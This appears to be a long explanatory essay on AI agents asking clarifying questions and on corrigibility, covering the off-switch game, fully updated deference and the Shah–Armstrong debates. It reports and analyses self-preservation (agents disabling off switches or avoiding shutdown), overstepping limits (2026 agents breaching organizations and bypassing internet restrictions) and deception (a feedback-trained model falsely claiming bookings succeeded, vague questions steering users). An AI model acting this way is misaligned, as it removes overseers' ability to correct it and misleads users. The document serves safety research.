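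Most of this use was in software, as The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out, so we can't tell from the data how the same agent behaves in other work. Developers could publish the rates separately for each domain, along with a sample of sessions in which people judge whether a question was needed.

Such data exists for chat. Zhang and colleagues took 5,000 real queries to a commercial assistant and found that over half lacked critical information. Seven models, from small open ones to frontier systems, asked a question in fewer than 11% of those cases, which is very low recall. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's 16.4%, which is a share of all turns in long coding sessions, whether or not anything was missing.

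### Simulated users make tests easier

Most of these results depend on simulated users. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with real people on τ-bench, a customer-service test in which a language model normally plays a customer who wants to change a flight or return a purchase. They replaced the model with 451 people across 165 tasks and kept the agent and the scoring the same. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and 77.8% with the top simulated users.

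Zhou attributes this to the same excessive cooperation that Suh and colleagues found in role-playing models. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its turns were polite, compared with 29% of people's, and 1% were very short, compared with 15.3% of people's. It gave all the details at the start, while a real person might open with little more than a name and the word "return".

The researchers scored 31 simulated users from 0 to 100 on how closely their behavior matched people's, including how they handled clarification. The best simulated user scored 76.0. Comparing one group of people with another gave a score of 92.9, so ordinary variation between people doesn't explain most of the best simulated user's shortfall from 100. Using a language model to judge the conversations adds another source of error, since GPT-5.1 rated their overall quality 18% higher than people did.

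A test can miss an agent's weakness at asking questions if the simulated user volunteers everything, because the agent has little left to ask about. The users in PrefDisco and InfoQuest give away as little as possible, so an agent that did badly with them might do better with someone talkative. The people in the τ-bench study played customers with goals the researchers had written, so they knew exactly what they were supposed to want.

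A test of whether the skill carries over should change one thing at a time. If an agent scored 78% with simulated users in its original domain and 64% with real people in a new one, the whole drop could come from the switch to real people. A tester would need results for both kinds of user in both domains to know how much the domain mattered.

Zhou describes a three-week trial in which 17 professional developers used a coding agent for their own goals. A second model inferred those goals and remembered the developers' preferences between sessions. Over 209 sessions, the developers accepted 86% of the second model's suggestions. This suggests that inferring preferences can help in real work, but the trial covered only coding, and the acceptance rate doesn't show how the developers would have done without the second model.

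### A general skill or broad training

An agent that does well in a new domain may have a general skill of working out what it needs to know, checking what it already has and asking about the rest. Or its training may have covered so many kinds of request that the new ones resemble something it practised. The difference may not matter much for everyday requests, but it matters for work unlike anything in the training, where an agent that relies on resemblance would have no basis for choosing its questions.

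Broad coverage in the training data could explain every positive result so far. The finance conversations may have taught He and colleagues' model what it needed for banking, and DialogGRPO's training data was broad by design. The best evidence for a general skill is the improvement from questions that only sound ambiguous, because it suggests the model learned to check the context rather than just react to the wording.

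The training method could also affect which of the two an agent learns. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) found that fine-tuning on example conversations lowered GPT-4o's score on a writing task from 0.51 to 0.47 and Qwen-2.5's from 0.50 to 0.46. The paper concludes that imitation doesn't reliably teach a model to ask good questions in unfamiliar situations. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen-2.5's score to 0.65, which makes it the more promising method, but the experiment didn't test whether the skill transfers from writing to another kind of work.

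An experiment could separate the two explanations by using a domain that no model has read about:

1. The researchers invent a permit office on a fictional island and write a handbook for it.
2. They train several agents from the same base model on the same number of conversations. One practises asking in a single domain, another in four and another in sixteen. A control agent works through the same sixteen domains with complete instructions, so it learns the subjects but never needs to ask.
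3. They give every agent the handbook and check that all of them process complete applications equally well.
4. They mix in incomplete applications and measure recall, needless questions and the finished work.
5. They repeat the test in a domain close to the training, and then with real applicants.

The wording of an application must not reveal whether it is complete. Some incomplete applications should look finished to anyone who hasn't read the handbook, and some complete ones should seem vague until the agent checks the file.

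Suppose the agent trained on sixteen domains catches 75% of incomplete requests in the nearby domain and the control catches 15%. If the agent caught 65% at the permit office and the control again caught 15%, the agent would have learned something general, because no training domain resembled the office. If the agent caught only 20% there and the control 15%, most of the agent's success in the nearby domain would have come from training on similar domains. Comparing it with the agents trained on one and four domains would show whether variety helps even when none of the added domains is close to the test.

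A small difference would be hard to detect. Telling 20% from 15% reliably would take about 900 incomplete applications per agent, but Matsnev's tests had only about 50 incomplete tasks per domain. The researchers would also have to train each kind of agent several times, because a single training run can turn out unusually well or badly.

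## Judging whether uncertainty keeps an agent open to correction

An agent that is unsure what someone wants has a reason to ask her. It may also have a reason to let her switch it off, because her trying to do so is evidence that its plan is bad for her. If that reasoning holds, the uncertainty that leads an agent to ask clarifying questions should also make it less likely to resist correction.

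Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to resist being switched off, even if it has no survival instinct, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", as the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell put it.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used a small assistance game to study when a robot would let someone switch it off. The robot is considering an action and has three options:

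- It can act immediately and leave the person no chance to stop it, for example by disabling its off switch.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, which means that it announces the action and waits. The person then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

As in any assistance game, only the person knows how much the action is worth to her.

Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If the robot defers to someone who always judges correctly, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she chooses wrongly 20% of the time, deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2.

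| | Robot is 60% sure the action is good | Robot is 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | −2 | 9.7 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to someone who is always right | 6 | 9.9 |
| Defer to someone who is wrong 20% of the time | 3.2 | 7.88 |

If the robot is 60% sure that its action is good, it should defer to either person. At 99%, it should still defer to the person who is always right, but it does better to act than to defer to the one who makes mistakes, because most of the actions she stopped would be good. With these payoffs, the robot stops deferring to her once it is about 89% sure. If she were wrong only 5% of the time, it would keep deferring until it was about 97% sure.

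Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never does worse by deferring to a person who always chooses correctly than by taking the alternatives. Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. They compare this to the rule that free information never has negative expected value, because the robot learns from the person's decision whether the action is good for her. Whoever controls the switch must therefore base the decision on whether the action is good. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, waiting would be worth −1 to a robot that was 60% sure, and it would do better to switch itself off.

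Deferring to people who make mistakes isn't always right, even from their own point of view. One of the paper's examples is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. The car knows what it should do, and the toddler can't judge whether it is driving badly, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

For a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution, the paper gives a formula:

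incentive to defer = variance × responsiveness − |mean| × chance of correction

The mean and variance describe the robot's belief about what the action is worth to the person. Responsiveness is how much her chance of allowing the action rises, on average, for each extra unit it is worth to her. The chance of correction is how likely she is to overrule the robot's best guess. Suppose the robot expects the action to be worth 1, and she would allow an action worth exactly 1 about 73% of the time. Compared with acting, deferring loses about 0.1 if the standard deviation of the robot's belief is 1, and gains about 0.6 if it is 3.

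Real beliefs and mistakes may not fit these curves. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

A designer can't make a robot safe simply by making it as unsure as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, and its usefulness fell further when it had more actions to choose from.

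The decision also depends on the stakes, as it does with clarifying questions. If the bad outcome were worth −1,000 instead of −20, a robot that was 99% sure of a good outcome would value acting at −0.1. It would value deferring at 5.92 with the person who is wrong 20% of the time, so it would still defer, as long as it knew how bad the outcome could be.

The game also assumes no penalty for interrupting the person. At 99%, deferring to someone who is always right is worth only 0.2 more than acting, so any penalty above 0.2 would make acting the better choice. Freedman and Gleave showed more generally in 2022 that the main results hold only if human feedback carries no penalty.

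### Fully updated deference

The robot in the table stopped deferring because it had become more confident, and an agent that is good at learning what people want will also become more confident over time. This is the problem of fully updated deference. The primary text is *Problem of fully updated deference*, an essay on the website Arbital. According to *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, the essay is a reply by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to Russell's group at Berkeley.

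The essay begins with the case for uncertainty. Suppose an AI thinks that one of three very different goals is the right one, that each is equally likely, and that people know which it is. Acting by itself, the AI would achieve a result worth 10 if it pursued the right goal and 0 if it pursued a wrong one. People would pursue the right goal, but they are less capable and would achieve only 6.

- If the AI picks a goal now, it can expect 3.3.
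- If it lets people shut it down and carry on without it, it can expect 6.
- If it avoids shutdown, studies people until it knows which goal is right and then pursues that goal, it can expect nearly 10.

An AI that considered only the first two options would have an incentive to welcome being shut down. The third option removes that incentive even before the AI has finished learning, because if it can foresee that it will know enough later, it already has a reason to avoid being shut down now.

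The same thing can happen in the off-switch game. Suppose the robot that is 60% sure could disable its switch, study the person and then judge the action with 99% accuracy. That plan is worth 0.6 × 0.99 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.01 × 20 = 5.86, compared with 3.2 for deferring to the person who makes mistakes. In the game, the robot's only source of information is the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those and then decide.

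The essay on updated deference considers several ways to prevent this:

- Designers could make the AI believe that it can't learn the right goal by watching people. But it only has a reason to defer if it thinks that what people do depends on which goal is right, and in that case watching them is informative.
- They could make it believe that people's behaviour fits several goals equally well. But then people must be doing something that is fairly good for all of those goals, and a more capable AI could probably find something even better for all of them.
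- They could give it uncertainty that no evidence can resolve. It would then act on the average of the remaining possibilities, just as if it had a single fixed goal.

Uncertainty about its goal doesn't guarantee that an AI will defer to people at the start. If the only two candidate goals are a universe of paperclips and a universe of staples, the AI can fill half the universe with each, which probably scores better on average across the two goals than anything people would do.

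The essay's conclusion depends on which values the AI would eventually learn. If it would learn the right ones, designers wouldn't need to correct it. If it would learn the wrong ones, it would resist correction much as an AI with a fixed wrong goal would, and it would also resist changes to the rule it uses to learn its goal. The uncertainty would therefore make no difference in the case where people most need to be able to intervene.

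An agent can stop deferring without doing harm. If the robot's 99% is accurate, acting serves the person better than waiting for her to approve. The argument is most worrying when an agent is confident and wrong. Suppose only 60% of the actions the robot felt 99% sure about were in fact good. It would believe it was gaining by acting, but it would take an expected loss of 2 instead of the expected gain of 3.2 from deferring.

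### What people may still know

Shah argues that an agent far more intelligent than people could still have reason to listen to them, because they may have information it lacks. Parents know much more than a young child, but when the child cries, they learn that something they are doing hurts, and they stop. In his view, many of the behaviours one would want from a correctable agent follow from this kind of gap in knowledge. An agent trying to achieve what people want would accept many kinds of correction, ask about their preferences and hand over resources on request.

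People keep acquiring new preferences and new private information, so an agent may never fully update. This is a good reply to the claim that its uncertainty must run out. An agent that had studied Alice for years might predict her choice of pie almost perfectly, but it couldn't know from her past that she woke up with toothache today. The remaining uncertainty also has to be large enough to matter, though. If the agent is 99% sure despite not knowing about the toothache, and Alice makes mistakes, it may still do better by its own calculation to act on its prediction than to defer to her.

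Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, worked out how private information affects deference when the person is perfectly rational. In one of their examples, an assistant has some code that deletes files. The user knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. The assistant knows whether the code is written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

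| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| User has version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| User has version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks "Shall I run it?" without saying what kind of code it has, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. They do better if the assistant runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, which is worth 1.75. The best plan therefore includes bypassing the user, even though she never makes a mistake and wants the same thing as the assistant.

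Garber and colleagues proved that an assistant can always defer without loss if it knows nothing relevant that the person doesn't, and that it never needs to defer if she knows nothing relevant that it doesn't. They also found that, between these two cases, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In another version of the example, there are three operating systems. When the user could see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant's best policy was to ask every time. When she could see the full number, its best policy was to run one type of code without asking. The extra information allowed a better division of decisions, which left fewer of them to her.

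Communication can remove the problem or make it worse. If the assistant says "This code is for version 1.0. Shall I run it?", the user can make the right choice in all four cases, and the result is worth 2. An assistant that can tell the user everything it knows can therefore always leave the decision to her. But if it can send only a limited number of messages, allowing one more can change it from always deferring to almost never deferring.

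A clarifying question has the opposite effect. If the assistant first asks which version she has, it knows everything she knows about the task and can also get a value of 2 without asking for approval. Skill at asking questions therefore makes an agent more useful but gives it less reason to leave decisions to people. An agent that is good at explaining what it knows would also help keep people in charge.

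An assistant could also do better, by its own measure, by keeping people less informed. Garber and colleagues studied users who ignore what they could infer from the assistant's decision to ask, and found that giving these users more information sometimes led to worse results overall. Emmons and colleagues (2024) found that in assistance games where neither side sees everything, the AI may similarly have a reason to tamper with what people can observe.

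These results assume ideal players, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. Their examples also last only one round. If the shared payoff captured everything the user cared about, she would want the assistant to follow the best plan, even when that meant not asking her. Garber and colleagues are concerned because a payoff function often leaves out some of what people want.

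### When the right goal is missing from the model

A critic who debated Shah online accepts that a parent responds to a crying child, but says the crying changes only the parent's beliefs about what hurts, because the parent already wanted the child to be well. A parent who wanted something else could understand the crying perfectly and carry on. Likewise, an agent with a wrong goal would judge any correction by that goal, and might hide the error so that nobody could fix it. The critic also points out that parents often overrule children because they think they know better, and that a very capable AI could do the same to adults.

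*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives examples of an uncertain agent with a faulty goal in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). In one, the agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The person knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer typed a plus sign instead of the minus. An agent with this bug thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. It is still unsure about θ, but it prefers the risky action in both cases, so nothing it learns about θ would change its choice.

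The bug coincides with a θ of 1 in 5% of cases, and these reduce the average result by 2.5. Even if everything goes perfectly in all other cases, they add only 1.45. Carey then tries several ways of letting the person shut the agent down:

- If the agent can choose whether to obey a shutdown instruction, the faulty version ignores it. The instruction is information about θ, which the agent thinks doesn't matter.
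- If the programmers hard-code the agent to obey, the person can first order the safe action, then shut the agent down if it takes the risky one. This is worth 0.9 on average.
- If the agent can avoid the situation in which the shutdown instruction works, the faulty version does so, and the average result is negative again.
- If the programmers add a large reward for being shut down, even an agent with the correct formula shuts down when it could be doing something useful, so the result is worth 0.
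- If shutting down earns the agent exactly what it would have expected from continuing, the faulty version accepts shutdown when avoiding it has a small cost. But it avoids shutdown if doing so brings even a small benefit, for example because it can use the button's parts for something else.

The theorems about deference assume that the robot's model is correct, so they don't cover these agents. Carey expects real systems to break that assumption. An agent can't consider every possible goal and world, so its designers will have to approximate, and any approximation could contain a mistake. A wrong prior, for example, could cause the same problem as a wrong sign.

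The agent may also miss such a mistake when it checks its own predictions. Carey considers a proposal by Milli and colleagues in which the agent follows orders for a while and takes over only if its model would have predicted them. Suppose the agent can't tell two actions apart, one good and one bad. If the person repeatedly chooses the good one, the agent's predictions seem perfect, but once it takes over, it performs the bad one every time.

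The off-switch game shows how an agent can interpret a correction and still not act on it. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that its action is good, and thinks the person presses the wrong button 20% of the time. When she tries to stop it, the odds that the action is good fall from 99 to 1 to about 25 to 1. The robot is still 96% sure, so it concludes that she has probably made a mistake. If two more people with independent judgement also tried to stop it, its confidence would fall to about 61%, and it would prefer to switch itself off. But if it had started with zero probability that the action was bad, no number of people could persuade it, just as the robot can't learn that Alice wants peach when peach isn't on its list.

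It matters a great deal whether an agent gives the true goal a small probability or none. Designers could reserve some probability for goals they haven't thought of, but the agent would need some idea of how people with such goals behave. Carey instead wants the shutdown mechanism to depend on as little of the system as possible. It should be a small module that programmers can check thoroughly, and work even if they got the prior, the reward function or the list of actions wrong. The rest of the agent should have no incentive to remove it. Carey thinks such a system could probably be described within the assistance-game framework, but doesn't provide one.

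The sign error is an invented example, so it isn't evidence of how common or serious these mistakes would be. But it shows that uncertainty about a goal protects people only from mistakes the agent considers possible.

### Two meanings of corrigibility

Shah and his critic are partly arguing about different properties. Shah describes a broad kind of corrigibility, which he associates with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. An agent that is corrigible in this sense learns about the user's preferences, accepts corrections about what it should do, and generally keeps trying to help. Shutdown is only a small part of this kind of corrigibility, and discussions of it often don't mention shutdown. The critic doubts that Christiano would call an agent corrigible if it deferred only because it lacked information.

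MIRI's notion of corrigibility centres on shutdown and modification. The definition by Soares and colleagues (2015), which *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes, describes an AI that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention" even though rational agents would normally have incentives to resist. The phrase "what its creators regard as" means that the agent has to cooperate even if it thinks its creators are making a mistake. *ARCHES* compares an AI without this property to an employee crafty enough to use legal technicalities to avoid being fired.

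Carey summarises what the shutdown-centred notion requires:

- The agent has an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to stop people from pressing the button.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself.
- It creates other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.

An assistance-game agent can easily have the broad property without this one. Suppose Alice's robot asks about the filling, switches from apple to cherry when she corrects it, and puts down the knife when she looks worried. If it then becomes 99% sure that she is pressing its off switch by accident, it may keep baking. It might still count as a helpful robot that knows her well under the broad definition, but it fails the main test of MIRI's definition.

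Shah largely accepts this. He expects that most assistance-game agents wouldn't meet the shutdown requirements, even early on, and he thinks shutdown may be especially unnatural for a goal-directed agent to accept. But he sees these agents' other behaviour as evidence against the stronger claim that corrigibility in general conflicts with pursuing goals effectively. He is also mainly interested in systems around or somewhat above human level, where people are more likely to know things the agent doesn't.

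The critic wants corrigibility as a safeguard for when alignment has failed, and has the better argument on that point. Deference that comes from uncertainty works best when the agent already aims to help people and only lacks information about how. Whether training can reliably give an agent that aim is a separate problem. If it can, Shah's kind of correctability would be valuable because it would prevent many ordinary mistakes, even if it wouldn't stop an agent whose goal was wrong.

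### What the July 2026 paper adds

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use "corrigible" in a third way. They call a robot corrigible if the person can steer it towards any goal on its list, however low a probability the robot initially gave that goal.

An agent can be confident and still respond to people if it expects them to choose actions that show what they want. Suppose a robot gives Alice's real goal a probability of only 1%, and she then signals that goal. If the robot assumes that people signal the wrong goal 20% of the time, its probability for the real one rises only to about 4%. If it assumes they do so 0.1% of the time, the probability rises to 91%. Both robots were equally sure before she signalled, but only the second would change course. This partly answers the problem of fully updated deference, because the robot doesn't need to stay uncertain to stay responsive.

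The robot may overreact to a slip. Suppose Alice signals the wrong goal 5% of the time, but the robot assumes she does so once in a thousand times. When she signals a goal that really had a 1% chance of being right, she will have slipped about 84% of the time, but the robot will nearly always believe her. If the mistake is easy to undo, she can correct it with her next move, so the risk may be acceptable for the sake of keeping her in control. The less likely the robot thought a goal was, the closer people have to come to the perfect rationality that the paper's theorem assumes.

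The paper also assumes that the right goal is on the robot's list, so it doesn't deal with Carey's cases. Its analysis leaves out moves that make no sense under any listed goal, such as placing a block far away from the others. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac say that a robot that saw such a move would typically lose confidence and choose not to act. That would be a useful safeguard when the right goal is missing from the list, but their theorem doesn't guarantee it.

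The robot also has no off switch. A designer could add "stop" to the list of goals and give that goal its own signal, so that Alice could stop the robot even when it was sure she wanted a pie. This would come closer to what MIRI wants, but only if the robot had no reason to avoid receiving the signal and the rest of its program was correct. A robot with a sign error like the one in Carey's example could understand that Alice wanted it to stop, but calculate that stopping was the worst thing it could do for her.

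## Judging whether asking lowers catastrophic risk

An agent could cause a catastrophe by misreading a goal, resisting correction, pursuing a motive of its own or serving a harmful user. Uncertainty about the goal gives the agent only a partial reason to accept correction, so the argument that asking makes AI safer depends mainly on whether asking reduces the other three risks.

### Misread goals

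Shah gives two examples of an AI that misreads what its user wants. In one, an AI injects its user with heroin because it predicts that he will then want more. In the other, an AI doesn't know whether its user would rather explore space or stay on Earth. It guesses that he would rather stay and irreversibly takes away his choice. Asking first could have prevented both mistakes without the designers having to anticipate heroin or space travel.

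Fixed rules are a poor substitute for asking people what they value. In 2019, Shah summarised an example of Armstrong's in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research. A robot's fastest route involves kicking a bucket of water into a pool. The robot can't undo this, but normally nobody would mind. If the water contains a special mixture of salts for an industrial process, though, the robot shouldn't kick it. A rule about reversibility would treat both buckets alike. Shah agreed with Armstrong that an AI with no information about what people value can't easily avoid catastrophes and still be useful. The robot could get some of that information by asking whether anyone needs the water.

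The same issue covers Matthew Barnett's suggestion to penalise an AI for having large effects on the world until it is confident that it has learned the right goal. An agent that also asked questions could start cautious and gain more freedom as people answered them.

To illustrate how much asking could help, suppose an agent takes 1,000 irreversible actions a year, and 1 in 10,000 of them would be a disaster because the agent has misread what people want.

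| What happens | Chance of at least one disaster in a year |
|---|---|
| The agent never asks | 9.5% |
| It asks every time, and people stop 90% of the bad actions | 1.0% |
| It asks every time, but people get careless and stop only half | 4.9% |
| It has doubts about a quarter of the bad actions and asks about those, and people stop 90% of them | 7.5% |

Today's agents are probably closest to the last row, since the agents Huang and colleagues tested seldom asked when the constraints were missing. A developer could instead make an agent ask before certain kinds of dangerous action, whether or not it has doubts. That would catch errors the agent doesn't suspect. But people who get nearly three requests a day might start approving them without reading them.

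Misunderstandings may also not be the errors most likely to cause extinction. In AI Impacts' August 2019 interview, *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah said that if misaligned AI led to extinction, it would almost certainly have deceived people, because otherwise they would notice what it was doing and turn it off. An agent that has merely misunderstood its user has no reason to hide its plans. If Shah is right, asking mainly helps prevent accidents that humanity would survive, although a fast enough accident could still kill many people before anyone reacted.

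Shah allowed for one exception, in which people gradually hand over the economy to AI systems that do each job better, until people have little say in how it runs. This could happen without any system deceiving anyone. Assistants that ask good questions might speed it up, since people would have more reason to trust them with other jobs.

### What an agent must know before it can ask

In 2021, Shah and Armstrong debated how much a safe AI has to know about human values. Armstrong started from the premise that a powerful AI can't avoid affecting the world. People want it to avoid large or dangerous effects, but what counts as large or dangerous depends on what people care about. Suppose an AI's work has slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will change the planets' orbits within a billion years. If the AI judged effects by how much mass they displaced, it would treat killing everyone to correct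 the orbits as a minor side effect.

Stuart Armstrong concluded that an AI needs to understand human values well and be able to extend them to situations nobody has faced. He calls the general ability "concept extrapolation". AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) gives the examples of extending the concept of mass after learning about special relativity, and deciding whether a new combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog. If someone developed imperfect copies of human minds, an AI might have to extend the concepts of "death" and "suffering" to them.

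Shah agreed that a safe AI would know something about human values, and pointed out that GPT-3 already knew a lot about them. But he didn't see why it would need to know nearly all of them. He compared it to a well-motivated personal assistant. Suppose an AI knows that its actions will determine which of two new AI designs someone deploys, and that either would take the world into unfamiliar territory. Shah would have it do the following:

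- It tells people about both designs, gives them accurate and useful information about the consequences, and asks which they prefer.
- If it can predict all their possible responses, and their choice would depend on something like the order of its questions, it asks how they want it to ask.
- If that doesn't settle the matter, it picks at random or takes an average.
- If there is no time to ask, it acts on its best guess about what they would prefer.

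Armstrong, in *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?*, replied that requiring an AI to ask only works if the AI is well-motivated. An AI that wished people harm would use all its ingenuity to get around the spirit of the requirement. An AI that cared about nothing except the requirement might fill the universe with pseudo-humans who constantly gave it feedback.

Armstrong then argued that even a well-motivated AI would need to know a lot about human values to ask well. "Shall I move six centimetres to the right?" is usually a pointless question, but it matters a great deal if a cat is trapped between the AI and the wall. The AI also has to interpret the answer, phrase its questions so that they reveal what people really want, and recognise when to ask *how* to ask. All of this is much easier for an AI that already knows people's values, including those they would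 arrive at on reflection, and Armstrong doubted that it was possible without that knowledge.

To see that the move matters in the cat example, the AI only has to notice the cat and know that crushing animals is bad. It doesn't need an opinion about copies of human minds, so the example doesn't show that an AI needs to know nearly all human values. Once it knows about the cat and the harm, it hardly needs to ask, because it can wait until the cat has gone. The bucket example is a better test, because the robot can't tell by looking at the water that a factory needs it. But the robot mostly lacks knowledge of the factory, which even a complete theory of human values wouldn't supply.

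Armstrong's argument is stronger when people haven't made up their minds. If the wording of a question determines the answer, an AI that chooses the wording also chooses the answer. Asking people how they want to be asked may have the same problem, because the AI would also choose the wording of that question. Armstrong considered requiring the AI to do this once it can get any answer it likes. But a very capable AI might have that ability from the start, and would then have to discuss the wording of every question about six centimetres.

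Shah's suggestion of picking at random at least takes the decision away from the AI. Suppose people choose whichever design they hear about first. An AI that tosses a coin to decide the order gives each design an equal chance, even if it could have predicted and controlled the result. This is fair, but it's a poor way to make an irreversible decision.

### Could Alice help an alien?

Shah objected that a human, Alice, who wanted to help Bob could meet all of Armstrong's requirements without knowing what Bob would want after ideal reflection. He thought she could also help an alien. She would make mistakes, but presumably none that threatened the alien's whole species, unless the alien had very strange values, such as a belief that the worst possible thing is for anyone ever to say a particular word.

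Armstrong didn't think Alice could help an alien that was different enough from her. Without a theory of how its mind worked, she would interpret what it said and did as if it were human. Shah replied that Alice would start by learning how its mind worked, and would be very conservative until she had. He found it surprising that an intelligent Alice might be unable to learn this at all.

Armstrong responded with a story about an alien who studies humans. Members of her species are sincere when they speak in public with strong emotion, so she assumes that humans are too. She finds plenty of evidence for this, since people praise the powerful in public, mock them in private, and then obey them, which suggests to her that the praise is what they mean. Efforts to correct her only make her theory worse. If someone calmly explains her mistake in private, she discounts the explanation because it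 is calm and private. If they try again with an emotional public speech, it sounds false because they have staged it for her benefit.

A commenter was surprised by the alien's confidence, and would have expected a mind that couldn't understand humans to be too unsure to act. This is a fair objection, because the story depends on the alien being both wrong and certain. An agent that stays unsure can follow Shah's advice to be conservative, but this assumes it can wait safely. An AI that runs an electricity grid can't simply stop while it works out what people mean.

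Current language models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so they are more like Alice helping Bob than like the alien in Armstrong's story. This supports Shah's view of how much an AI can find out. According to Armstrong, he and Shah also agree that an AI can be aligned without knowing all human values, provided it has enough basic assumptions to work out the rest as needed. Shah thinks a system of human feedback could provide those assumptions, while Armstrong thinks feedback works best when the AI is already well aligned. Armstrong suggests combining feedback with other ways of learning values, so that each improves the other.

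But Shah's proposal starts with an AI that wants to help. Alice can help the alien without knowing everything it values because she cares what happens to it, and being good at asking questions wouldn't make her care.

### A wish to help or a habit of asking

Rewarding an agent for asking during training doesn't establish why it asks. Woodward and colleagues' assistant, for example, learned to approach the principal when it needed information. It might have wanted to help, or it might have learned a series of moves that led to points. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in every game where the agent earns points by helping the principal.

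Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he was excited about this experiment because he wanted agents to treat everything they sense as evidence about what people want, instead of relying on a special reward signal. He thought assistants would work reasonably well with real people in such simple worlds, where the principal has only a few sensible strategies, but not in more complex ones. Zachary Robertson, who summarised the experiment, was concerned that training from images had failed 64% of the time. Both were discussing how well the skill would generalise, not whether the assistant had acquired a wish to help.

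In the AI Impacts interview, Shah said he thinks training gives a system many rules of thumb that tend to earn reward, without a separate goal that someone could take out and inspect. He found this mildly reassuring, because such a system may be easier to correct and less single-minded about gaining power. But if he is right, practice in asking questions is also less likely to produce a general desire to help. The agent might learn to ask only in situations that resemble the ones where asking earned a reward.

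More advanced systems might develop goals of their own. Shah thought this likely if current techniques led to human-level AI within about two decades, and saw a risk that a system's abilities would carry over to new situations while its objective didn't. For example, evolution produced humans who are good at planning, but many use that ability for things other than having as many children as possible. An agent could similarly keep its skill at asking in a new domain but use it for a different purpose, and it would still pass a test of whether the skill transfers.

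Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, is more hopeful about imperfect motives. He wrote the essay shortly before starting a job at Anthropic, but spoke only for himself. He argues that an AI doesn't have to share people's long-term goals as long as it follows instructions safely and refuses to deceive people, resist shutdown or otherwise go rogue. Its motives for doing so can be quite unlike human ones, just as image classifiers can be reliable enough to use even though they make mistakes that no person would make.

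If Carlsmith is right, a habit of asking could be enough. An agent that always checked before exceeding its authority would be safe in that respect, even if it checked for strange reasons. The habit would have to hold in every dangerous situation the agent actually encountered, not every imaginable one. Carlsmith points out that current models' good behaviour carries over fairly well to unfamiliar inputs. He complains that people who worry about alignment often count the bad surprises as evidence and ignore the good ones.

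Carlsmith also lists several problems that this doesn't solve. An AI might only pretend to have good motives during training. Strange motives are harder to predict in new situations. An AI with a long-term goal could look for the nearest strategy that its other motives don't rule out. If it has learned never to delete files without approval, for instance, it could word its request so that the user approves without thinking. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in AIs that are smarter than humans.

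An agent could keep the habit of asking questions but stop being honest when it asks them. Suppose an agent gets 1 point for finishing a task and 0 if the user stops it, and it has found a problem that the user doesn't know about. If it explains the problem and asks whether to continue, the user agrees 30% of the time, so it averages 0.3 points. If it only asks "Shall I continue as planned?", the user agrees 90% of the time, so it averages 0.9. Training on completed tasks would favour the vague question, and a tester who only counted questions would see no difference.

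Several agents exceeded their authorised scope in 2026, and unclear limits were probably only part of the reason. In July, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the breaches happened in misconfigured tests, so the agents may not have known their limits, and asking might have helped. In September, an OpenAI agent got around a restriction on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. This looks more like disregard for a limit the agent had already encountered.

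### Questions that steer people

An agent can use a question to influence someone as well as to learn from them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training can teach a model to influence people without anyone intending it.

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. Language models played the users and gave the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down, and the researchers repeatedly retrained the model to get more positive feedback. In one setting, the model helped users book things such as flights, but its booking tool always produced an error. Users tended to give negative feedback when it mentioned the error, and they couldn't see what the tool had done. The model learned to do three things instead:

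- It claimed that the booking had succeeded.
- It tried to put users off, for example by asking, "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"
- It carried on as though it hadn't tried to book, for example by asking for more information.

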